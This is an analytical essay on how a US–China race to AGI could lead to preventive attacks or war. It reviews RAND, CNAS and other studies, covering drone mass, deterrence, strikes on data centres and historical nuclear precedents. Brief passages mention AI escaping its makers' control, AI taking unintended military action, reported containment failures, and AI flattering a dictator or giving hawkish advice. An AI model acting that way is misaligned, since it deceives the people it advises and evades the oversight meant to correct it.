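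Export controls also matter more in the 2025 report than in the 2023 paper. The 2023 paper described AI as having no obvious inputs for governments to control, because data and computing power were widely available. The 2025 report treats advanced chips as something governments can withhold. If this is right, the United States has a way to slow China without fighting, but China has a specific grievance and might seize Taiwan for its chip factories. Seizing them would achieve little if AGI turned out to be cheap to build, as in the Wild Frontier scenario. Pavel and colleagues concede that the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario depends on the assumption that control of a few key points in the supply chain can hold a rival back.

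The interviews give little help in judging how likely a war between great powers to stop AGI is, because the interviewers' script left it out of the outcomes that experts were asked to compare for likelihood. The scripted outcomes were a renaissance under human control, a halt to AGI, rule by AI, domination by one country or alliance, and anarchy. The interviews are better evidence for the importance of centralisation, which the experts raised repeatedly, and of relations between the United States and China, on which they thought any global agreement would depend.

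Dictators often get bad information because subordinates tell them what they want to hear. In Authoritarian Advantage, Pavel and colleagues suggest that a loyal and truthful AGI could correct this. A better-informed leader might be less likely to start a war because he misjudged a rival's AI. But this assumes that the regime builds a truthful system, and developers who also fear the leader might build one that flatters him.

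### Four contests in future wars

The 2025 scenarios do not explain in detail how AGI would make an army stronger. In January 2026, Zachary Burdette and six other RAND researchers took up that question in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", one approach from each contest.

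Mass means large numbers of cheap weapons. Until recently a country that wanted to fly a thousand drones needed about a thousand trained people to fly them, and AI could remove that limit. ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes an example from the study in which 950 simple drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a model from the First World War, the work of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. In Lanchester's model every drone can fire at any enemy drone. A force with twice as many drones does twice as much damage each minute, and the enemy also has twice as many targets to destroy. Strength therefore rises with the square of numbers:

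strength = effectiveness of each drone × (number of drones)²

Each drone in a force of 475 would need to be four times as effective to match a force of 950, and each drone in a force of 300 would need to be about ten times as effective. A drone that costs twice as much as a simple one is therefore a bad purchase unless it is at least four times as effective.

The cheap swarm wins in this example, but under the model better drones can win if they are good enough, so ScienceBlog is wrong to add that the swarm wins "every time". Numbers also matter less when only a few drones can reach the fight at once, or when one weapon can destroy a whole swarm. Still, because the model squares numbers, an air force that buys a few superb aircraft, as the American one does, is at a severe disadvantage. China makes most of the world's small drones, so a shift towards using them in large numbers might favour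 China even if an American company built AGI first.

AI can search satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts, which should help the side trying to find enemy forces. The side trying to hide can respond with deception. An army that cannot conceal a missile launcher can surround it with ten convincing decoys, and an enemy who cannot tell them apart has to attack all eleven. AI could help to fake matching radio traffic and movements. The survival of nuclear forces depends on the same contest between hiding and finding. Burdette and colleagues' advice implies that better sensors will not simply make everything visible.

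AI could favour either centralised command or mission command, a decentralised form in which a senior officer sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A headquarters with AGI might follow every unit at once and direct each better than its own officer could. But it would need reliable communications, which an enemy would jam or cut, and destroying the headquarters would paralyse the army. AI that runs on a vehicle or a laptop could give a small unit some of the planning ability of a general's staff, and would keep working after the link to headquarters failed.

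In the cyber contest, resilience means being able to keep fighting after an enemy has broken in. Backups, spare networks and practice at working without computers are valuable whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They also reduce what an enemy could gain from the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described, because the attacker's advantage lasts only until the network recovers.

Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary, as it must be, because no army that relies on AI to this extent has yet fought a war. A simple equation for a drone battle also leaves out most of what decides wars, such as supply, morale and political will. But all four recommendations would take a long time to carry out, because an army would have to buy different weapons, build factories to make them, retrain its officers and accept that junior commanders will make decisions.

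### Why invention may matter less than adoption

Civilian technology has followed a similar course. In the late nineteenth century, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because the machines still stood in rows along the same drive shafts. Large gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. Countries that had not invented the electric motor could make these changes just as well as those that had.

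Software is easy to copy, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 report that a "fast follower" might get most of the benefits of AGI. But they add that a follower with too few chips may be unable to run the model on the scale that a whole economy or army needs. In a July 2025 essay, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, and Jim Mitre describe the competition over AI as several races at once. A country that lost the race to build the best model could still do well in another.

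The closest counterpart to the RAND studies is *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It considers a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". AGI would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not.

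Pavel and colleagues sort their futures by who ends up stronger, while Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could increase or reduce a country's power. It could speed up economic growth, strengthen a government's influence over what people around the world read and watch, and create new military capabilities. It could also escape its makers' control, and the other changes could have political effects, such as unrest over lost jobs. A country could therefore gain in one way while losing in another. For example, a government might add 5 per cent a year to its economy but lose much of the benefit to strikes and riots, or its own AI might do more damage than any enemy.

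Stokes also doubts that China is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as American companies are. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If the Chinese government cared more about useful robots and factory software than about AGI, it would be less likely to see an American AGI as the end of its hopes. The Chinese leaders in Mushroom Cloud Computing take almost the opposite view.

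Despite these doubts about the power of AGI, Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing the technology. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first. This fits the rest of his argument, since a country that can catch up has less need to attack.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, drew attention to the most extreme form of intervention. The Taiwanese news report *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (蕃新聞, 2026) said that Stokes, at an online event in early September, urged the Pentagon and other agencies to work out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to physical attacks on Chinese data centres, and acknowledged that such attacks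 could lead to full-scale war between the United States and China. The arms analyst William Hartung called it reckless to risk war between nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI.

Within about ten days of the American proposal to plan for intervention, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, replied that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wanted it to respond by striking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States, and to keep building up its nuclear arsenal as the final "trump card". He said his purpose was to deter an attack. Neither Hu nor Stokes speaks for a government, but the proposal drew this public call for nuclear strength before anyone had built AGI.

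### What a slow shift would do to a rival's fear

If American power grew over ten years because companies adopted AI faster and the army bought better drones, Chinese leaders would face no clear deadline for acting. They could use those years to copy the technology, steal it, find allies or build more missiles. They would also have few useful targets to bomb, since destroying a data centre might delay a training run but would not undo productivity gains in thousands of firms or remove drones from an army's warehouses. A sudden wonder weapon would leave them less time, and they might think they could solve the problem by destroying a single laboratory.

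Uncertainty is also a reason to wait. A government that attacked a nuclear-armed rival would accept an immediate and possibly ruinous war to avoid a decline that might never come. If Stokes is right that AGI sometimes fails to produce power, the rival could spend heavily on AGI and gain little.

A slow shift could still frighten a rival if it looked permanent. A separate RAND report introduces the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", in which AI raises output, the leader reinvests the gains in more AI, and the gap keeps widening. If two economies start level, and AI lets one grow at 10 per cent a year while the other grows at 4 per cent, the first is about 75 per cent larger after ten years and three times as large after 20. If the second country instead catches up in AI after two years and then grows equally fast, the gap stays at about 12 per cent. A government could accept a stable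 gap like this, but if it expected the gap to keep widening, it might conclude that its position would never again be as strong as it was now.

Pavel and colleagues use Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor as the precedent for Mushroom Cloud Computing. Japan faced both long-term decline and a deadline. It depended on American oil, and after the United States cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, it had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders could calculate roughly when their navy would no longer be able to fight. Chip controls put less immediate pressure on China, because the chips it already owns keep working and its own factories can make others. But the controls might create a similar deadline if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was a year away and that they could not build it without the restricted chips.

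In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI gives governments more opportunity to miscalculate, and that faster development could make relations more stable by showing sooner what AGI can do. Her argument is strongest where neither side can tell how far the other has progressed, and weaker where the change consists of factories, drones and economic growth, which outsiders can observe.

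Leaders' expectations about AGI may affect their decisions before anyone knows how fast it will shift the balance of power. In Predd and colleagues' simulated crises, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage advised a more aggressive response.

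## When a state might attack to stop a rival's AGI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how beliefs like these could lead a government to use force. They set aside the technical questions and ask what would happen to international stability if rapid progress towards AGI continued. RAND published the first version in May 2025 and later a revised one, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

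Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They made this comparison about preventive wars in May 2025 but about preventive attacks in the revision, where they still call the probability of war low. The change matters because a government can attack without starting a war, as Israel did at Osirak, so sabotage or a single air raid could be more likely than war.

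War destroys things that both sides want, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting. A state might still attack early because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. In an example from the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, one country is about to build a superweapon and its rival is considering attacking first. Both might do better if the rival did not attack and instead paid the builder to promise never to use the weapon. But once the builder has the weapon, it can break the promise and take what it likes, so the rival has little reason to pay. James Fearon set out this explanation of war in a 1995 article that Burdette and Demelash cite. The problem applies even to sincere promises, because an American president who sincerely pledged not to use AGI against China could not bind the next president.

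### The four variables

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects to become much weaker than a hostile rival and thinks force is a cost-effective way to prevent that. They consider four variables: the characteristics of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes these variables in *Import AI 430*, an October 2025 issue of his newsletter.

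Burdette and Demelash judge that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. A leader who held all these beliefs would see little point in waiting. A slow shift would leave time to catch up, and a sudden advantage that lasted only six months might not be worth a war.

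Expectations of this kind vary enormously. Burdette and Demelash also cite *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, in which the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. His estimate is for the AI of his time, not AGI. Still, a leader who expected a rival's economy to double in a few years might have an economic reason to attack, but not one who expected AGI to bring a gain only a few times larger than Acemoglu's estimate.

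The effectiveness of an attack depends on how developers reach AGI. If they get there by hyperscaling, training models on ever more computing power, the project will need a small number of enormous data centres, which make good targets. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's conflict with the United States, Iranian drones damaged buildings and interrupted power at three Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage.

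But damaging three buildings is much easier than stopping a national AI project. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The developers would also remember what they had learned, and someone could carry a copy of a finished model out of the building on a few hard drives. To make attacks even less effective, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that no project depends on a few critical sites. If AGI came from a better algorithm that ran on modest hardware, an attacker might have no useful target.

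The consequences for the attacker depend heavily on the method. Deniable sabotage may bring few, while a government that fires missiles at a data centre has to expect retaliation in kind, sanctions and anger from its allies. Mueller gives a fuller typology of these methods in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Methods with milder consequences for the attacker tend to achieve less. Stuxnet damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them within months. AGI could change this if it made sabotage both deniable and devastating, but it could equally help defenders detect the sabotage.

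Leaders may also think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Burdette and Demelash include here both the fear that a stronger rival will attack and the fear that it will make excessive demands. A leader who expects a war in ten years whatever happens sees a choice between fighting now and fighting later from a weaker position.

German leaders reasoned this way in 1914, fearing that Russia's rearmament, due for completion in about 1917, would make a later war unwinnable. As war began, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of the iron dice rolling, and Burdette and Demelash use the same image for leaders who might gamble on stopping a rival's AGI. In *The Iron Dice*, a study of fatalism and war, Tierney (2024) argues that leaders of nondemocratic regimes are more prone to fatalism than democratic leaders, especially when they face a disaster of their own making. If Tierney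 is right, Chinese leaders who had neglected AI and then saw an American AGI coming might be particularly dangerous. AGI itself has little effect on this variable, which depends mainly on the two governments' wider relationship, including over Taiwan and trade.

### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Burdette and Demelash. Suppose a leader believes there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival with AGI will inflict a loss of 100. An attack on the rival's AI project has a 25 per cent chance of preventing that loss, but the leader would lose 15 through retaliation, sanctions and reduced trade.

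expected gain from attacking = loss × belief that the rival will inflict it × chance that the attack prevents it

The expected gain is 100 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 10. This is less than the cost of 15, so the leader does better to hold back. If the belief rises to 80 per cent, the gain rises to 20 and attacking becomes the better choice, although neither country has built or moved anything. The choice reverses at a belief of 60 per cent, where gain and cost are equal, and two advisers could easily hold estimates on either side of that figure.

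The other variables can also reverse the choice. If the rival disperses its data centres and cuts the attack's chance of success to 15 per cent, the gain falls to 12 even at the higher belief, and the leader holds back again. Fatalism makes an attack more likely. If the leader thinks that 10 of the 15 in losses will come anyway, in a later war, attacking now adds only 5, and it looks worthwhile even at a belief of 40 per cent.

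Nuclear weapons affect the calculation mainly by raising the expected loss from attacking. If the attack has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, and the exchange counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss rises by 10, to 25. The expected gain can never exceed 25, so even a leader who was certain that the rival would inflict the loss the attack is meant to prevent could only break even. The result is very sensitive to that 1 per cent, though, and a leader whose generals were confident of keeping the fighting limited might put the chance at zero.

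### What governments did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Much of the research that Burdette and Demelash cite is about nuclear weapons. Governments' past decisions about whether to attack nuclear programmes are the best available evidence of how governments weigh these variables.

Several governments have attacked nuclear programmes in countries that had no nuclear weapon. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Both raids destroyed their targets, and neither country struck back at the time. Israel kept quiet about the 2007 raid for years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria's programme seems to have ended with its reactor, but Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret and had made more progress by 1991 than most outsiders realised. In June 2025, a month after the first version of Burdette and Demelash's study, Israel and then the United States bombed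 Iranian nuclear sites. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again.

Governments have been more cautious when the target could do serious harm. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea could deter an attack without nuclear weapons because it had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause enormous casualties. To avoid such a war, the administration negotiated instead and accepted some risk that North Korea would become a nuclear power. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 12 years later.

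In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb. President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the military risks and political damage of an attack. China tested its bomb in October 1964. The study's argument was about the size of the shift in power, the first of Burdette and Demelash's variables, and it turned out to be largely right.

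The closest precedent for an attack on a nuclear-armed great power came five years later, in 1969. After Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union had a far larger one. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the Soviet and Chinese governments opened talks that autumn.

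The record supports Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war over AGI is unlikely, since the United States and China can do each other far more harm than North Korea could have done in 1994. But there are few past cases, and less was at stake in them than some people expect with AGI. The State Department could tell the president that a Chinese nuclear bomb would change little. If an adviser told a president that Chinese AGI would put China permanently in charge of the world, the same weighing of costs and benefits could lead to the opposite decision.

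A state would also find a rival's AI project harder to judge than an enrichment plant, because satellites cannot see what the software can do. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work on power shifts Burdette and Demelash cite, argue that a state that can clearly observe a rival's arms programme can often deter it by threatening to attack. War becomes more likely when the programme is hard to see, because the rival may be tempted to cheat and the other state may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

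### Stopping a monopoly and keeping one

A state that is behind might attack to deny AGI to its rival, and a state that already has AGI might attack to stop anyone else from getting it. Burdette and Demelash consider the second kind of attack more likely.

Their ranking makes sense if AGI has already made its owner stronger. The owner knows what AGI can do, while a state without it must rely on forecasts. The owner might also use AGI to plan the attack, find the targets and block part of the retaliation. A state that is behind would be attacking a country at least its equal in AI, and might hasten the hostile use of AGI it was trying to prevent. In the example, this means the owner is more likely to succeed and would lose less by attacking.

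But the owner may have less at stake. If a rival catches up, the owner loses its superiority but does not face the domination that a country without AGI might. The ranking also assumes that AGI soon makes its owner more powerful. If adoption is slow, rivals could catch up before the monopoly has any military use.

The United States had a monopoly of this kind from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some Americans wanted to use them before the Soviet Union caught up. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and advised RAND, favoured attacking, but President Truman's government did not. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in reply. American intelligence also underestimated the speed of the Soviet programme. In September 1949, just after the first Soviet test but before identifying the explosion,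 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of its Air War College for telling a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within a week. This is only one case, but the monopoly ended without an attack even though the United States was stronger and the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Outside RAND, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a country that gets AGI first may have a reason to attack before others catch up. Burdette and Demelash identify the same motive, but Goldstein and Salib are less confident that nuclear deterrence will prevent such an attack.

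An attacker would also need to know when a monopoly was about to begin or end. In a report for the think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. But he warns that the phases could blur if AGI does not arrive at a distinct or visible moment. A Chinese government planning to attack when the United States was on the cusp might never know when to act. This uncertainty would usually favour waiting, but a nervous government might attack too early for fear of missing its chance.

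Stokes calls on the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres in case it suddenly finds itself behind after expecting to lead. He thinks China could surprise it with a technological breakthrough, even though the United States was months ahead in advanced models. But according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. Stealing the technology would be less dangerous, but 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) reports that he admits American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised to steal technical secrets.

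### Retaliation and nuclear escalation

Burdette and Demelash argue that leaders might take the risk only if they believed a rival's AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of enemies "committed to their destruction". They would also have to believe that they could prevent this by force without setting off a general war that "could guarantee the same fate". A general war between the United States and China could become nuclear, which might destroy the attacker's own country.

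Nuclear weapons therefore make an attack less likely, but only if leaders believe it could escalate. A leader may still order a cyberattack on a power station, or fire a few missiles at an empty building, if they think the conflict will stay limited. The victim may not see the attack as limited. If it killed hundreds of engineers, or disabled computers that the victim's nuclear forces also relied on, the victim's government would have to decide within hours whether a larger attack was under way.

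Mazarr's point about targets means that an attacker would have worse options. If a conventional strike could not destroy enough of the rival's AI industry, a leader would have to choose between a limited attack that would probably fail and a nuclear attack that would be more likely to succeed but would invite nuclear retaliation. Threatening to use nuclear weapons unless the rival stopped its AI project would avoid the immediate consequences of an attack, but the rival would doubt the threat because carrying it out would be suicidal.

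A government might still attack, and accept a substantial risk of nuclear war, if its leaders thought that a rival's AGI would end their country's independence. Burdette and Demelash put the danger of preventive conflict much lower than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM.

### Six routes to war

Preventive attack is only one way in which AI could lead to war. In July 2025 Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak considered six in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND summarized the six routes in a newsletter:

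- A state that gains a large military or economic advantage from AI might see new opportunities for aggression.
- A state that fears a rival's gains might attack to prevent them.
- If AI made war cheaper in lives and money, leaders might be readier to start one.
- Leaders facing economic and social upheaval caused by AI might look for a foreign enemy to distract the public.
- An AI system might take military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control, and so start a crisis or make one worse.
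- AI that advised leaders might give them wrong or very hawkish advice.

Burdette and his co-authors think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because what has restrained leaders in the past will continue to do so. Leaders usually try to manage crises and avoid escalating them. Nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further.

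These restraints work better against some routes than others. Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason not to attack for gain or out of fear. It would still apply if robots did most of the fighting, because cheap drones do not protect the attacker's cities. But it cannot deter accidents, because nobody decides to cause them. Guarding against accidents and bad advice requires human oversight, which is harder to maintain when machines act faster than people can check them. The containment failures of summer 2026 also give some reason to doubt that developers can always control their models. Even so, an accident would normally start a crisis rather than a war, and leaders would still have to decide how to respond.

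The routes could also combine. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network while Chinese leaders feared an American lead in AGI, those leaders might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. An AI adviser trained on war games might then recommend immediate retaliation. Each route may be unlikely by itself, but the chance of war is higher when several conditions arise together.

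The article and the working paper both assume that nuclear deterrence would keep working. If AGI could find missile submarines or disable a rival's nuclear command, the state that owned it would have less to lose by attacking, and four of the six routes would become more dangerous.

### Clark's dilemma

Jack Clark concluded from the working paper that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, if the leaders most likely to attack are those who believe in explosive growth and lasting first-mover advantages. The alternative is for people who work on AI policy to mostly keep quiet and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Clark writes that this sounds crazy and that most people would choose to inform leaders. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will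 change everything.

Clark has a stake in the answer because his company builds some of the most capable models and regularly tells governments how powerful these models will become. In the numerical example, a briefing that raised a leader's estimate from 40 to 80 per cent would be enough to cause an attack.

The best reply is, first, that silence is no longer possible, because Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. China would learn about American progress anyway. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, because the United States probably cannot secure them well enough to stop it. The paper adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts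 that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism may keep China calm for now, but if a breakthrough proved it wrong, China's leaders would have to revise their views quickly.

A leader who learns late has less time to think. In Predd and colleagues' exercises, the more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to stop people from acting on a frightening first impression. An official who had spent two years studying AGI would be more likely to ask how anyone knew that the rival's lead was decisive.

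Leaders also need to hear about AGI's limits. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI's military benefits are uncertain and easy to overstate. Armies adapt to their opponents, so even a perfect intelligence would have few chances for easy victories, and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers difficult. Policymakers who accept this have less reason for secrecy or a headlong race. They also have less to gain from attacking, because they expect to lose less if a rival builds AGI first.

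A leader's decision to attack depends only partly on believing that AGI is powerful. The 40 per cent in the example could combine an 80 per cent belief that AGI would give the rival decisive power with a 50 per cent belief that the rival would use that power to do harm. Even if the leader became certain of the first point, the combined belief would rise only to 50 per cent and the expected gain to 12.5, still below the cost of 15. The leader would attack only after also becoming more suspicious of the rival, and diplomats can help reduce that suspicion.

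The weakness in this reply is that if AGI would give its owner sudden, decisive and lasting power, an honest briefing would have to say so, and leaders who believed it would have a stronger reason to attack. But they would also have a reason to protect their own projects, as Burdette and Demelash advise and Clark himself recommends. Dispersed and hardened data centres are expensive and take years to build, and a government that does not believe in AGI will not pay for them.

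## What a state that expects to lose the race could do

A leader who thinks a rival is about to win the race to AGI has options besides bombing a data centre or doing nothing. Karl Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, July 2025) examines them. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted by an Argentine defence university, Mueller classifies the possible responses and concentrates on preventive actions that would undermine an opponent's AI development. Like Burdette and Demelash, he looks for the factors that would lead a government to attack, drawing on past shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons. He also considers a state that already has AGI and whose lead is being challenged.

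Two months later, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argued that AI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new motive for using force, such as insecurity or overconfidence, and deterrence then failed. He pointed out that hostility between states has always been common, but wars between them have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. A state that expects to lose the race may therefore badly want to stop its rival and still decide against using force.

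### The capabilities a loser would fear

Mueller lists four capabilities that AGI's advocates say the technology could give its owner. He calls them hypothetical:

- military and cyber offence that no other state could protect itself against
- defences that would make the owner invulnerable, even to a large nuclear strike
- economic growth explosive enough to change the distribution of power
- control of information good enough to manipulate and "reprogram" a rival's political system.

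The invulnerable defence would probably frighten a nuclear-armed rival most. As long as China's missiles can reach American cities, its leaders have some way to deter the United States, even if the American army is stronger or the American economy much richer. An invulnerable defence would remove that deterrent, and the United States could then use its other advantages more freely.

An unstoppable offence is nearly as frightening, because it might destroy the missiles before launch. The two capabilities are much more dangerous together. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles. A shield that stops 90 per cent lets ten through, and a surprise attack that destroys 90 per cent leaves ten to fire back. If the enemy has both, on average only one missile gets through. Neither capability has to be perfect, so the weaker country has reason to worry at the first sign of either.

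In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that analysts disagree about whether AI will find submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. They argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

The Soviet Union had a similar fear in 1983, when President Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm his country. But the Soviet Union did not attack. Its engineers planned ways to overwhelm or evade the shield, and at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev tried to confine the research to the laboratory. Soviet leaders had time for engineering and diplomacy because a working shield was decades away at best. Leaders who expected AGI to produce one within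 a year or two would have less time.

Control of information is a different sort of threat because nuclear weapons do little to deter it. If a rival used AI over two years to turn a population against its government, that government would have no obvious moment to retaliate and perhaps no proof of who was responsible. The Chinese Communist Party, which puts great effort into controlling what Chinese citizens read, might take this possibility more seriously than American strategists do. Explosive economic growth is the least urgent of the four threats, since even a very fast-growing economy needs years to build a larger army.

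### Following and stealing

The mildest response is to let the rival win and then catch up. Mueller warns that Chinese leaders might have no interest in attacking American AI projects because they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to be better at using it. Espionage would then be their priority, and an attack would be counterproductive because it would destroy what they hoped to steal and lead the surviving laboratories to tighten their security.

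The Soviet Union did something similar with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. The theft probably saved a year or two, though the Soviet Union still had to mine the uranium and build the reactors itself. A follower in AI would likewise need its own chips and power stations.

Two other contributors to the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, give a state that is behind more reason to be patient. They expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time and companies to publicise breakthroughs rather than hide them. Any lead would be temporary and its exact size uncertain, which they think gives states less reason for dramatic action. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

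Following the leader would work badly for China, however, if AGI could improve itself, as Mueller's definition says it can. By the time spies had copied one version, the leader might be using one several generations better, and the leader's AGI might also be good at catching spies.

Another reason China might stay calm, according to Mueller, is that its leaders might doubt Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private American laboratory. The laboratory might refuse military work or fight the government in court. China would then face a powerful company whose interests only partly matched the Pentagon's.

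This doubt is less reassuring than it appears. The US government has wide emergency powers over industry, and in a crisis it might take control of a laboratory within weeks. Doubts about control can also cause alarm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Mazarr quotes, argue that a rival's AI would threaten other states' survival even if the rival lost control of it. If the United States were losing, its leaders would have less reason to hope that a Chinese AGI would stay out of the army's control, because Mueller describes China's AI sector as more centrally controlled.

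### Targets and means

If a government does decide to act, Mueller sees three broad kinds of target. The first is infrastructure, which includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, the power supply and factories that build products containing AI. The second is AI models. The third is people, from researchers to investors, whom an attacker might harm or intimidate.

He lists equally varied means, including conventional strikes (especially by long-range missiles), cyberattack, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats, and psychological and information warfare. He writes that governments have used or considered nearly all of them to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. Russia, Ukraine and Israel have more recently used such methods against their enemies' conventional weapons.

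The campaign against Iraq's Osirak reactor included several of these methods before the air raid of 1981. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli agents, blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse shortly before they were due to be shipped to Iraq. In June 1980 someone murdered Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian scientist working for the Iraqi programme, in a Paris hotel. These early attacks delayed Iraq and left room for denial. The air raid destroyed the reactor, but it was clear that Israel was responsible.

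Mueller thinks two features of an attack do most to shape the response to it. One is its extremity, meaning how destructive and outrageous it is, and the other is how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. He does not rank the means himself in the September chapter, but on these two features a ranking from mild to extreme would look roughly like this:

| Response | Extremity | Would the victim know who did it? | Past example |
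|---|---|---|---|
| Following fast and stealing the technology | Not an attack | Sometimes, often years later | Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project |
| Information warfare | Low | Often only in part | Soviet campaign against the American neutron bomb, 1977–78 |
| Cyberattack or quiet sabotage | Low to moderate | Hard to prove | Stuxnet |
| Assassination | High | Often suspected, seldom admitted | Killings of Iranian nuclear scientists from 2010 |
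| Conventional strike | Very high | Yes | Israel's raid on Osirak, 1981 |
| Explicit nuclear threat | Extreme, even if nobody fires | Yes, because the threat has to come with a demand | Soviet threats to Britain and France over Suez, 1956 |
| Nuclear attack | The most extreme | Yes | None against a rival's weapons programme |

Mueller expects attacks small enough to hide to have more limited effects, but the lower rows are not always more effective. A missile might destroy one building out of hundreds, while a subtle fault in a model's code could waste months of work before anyone noticed.

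A losing state also has less to fear from retaliation in kind. Mueller compares it to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If each country destroyed the other's best data centre, the leader would lose the more valuable one. He concludes that the leader would have to threaten the attacker with greater harm than damage to its AI sector. But a harsher punishment would make a larger war more likely, and the attacker may doubt that the leader would carry out the threat.

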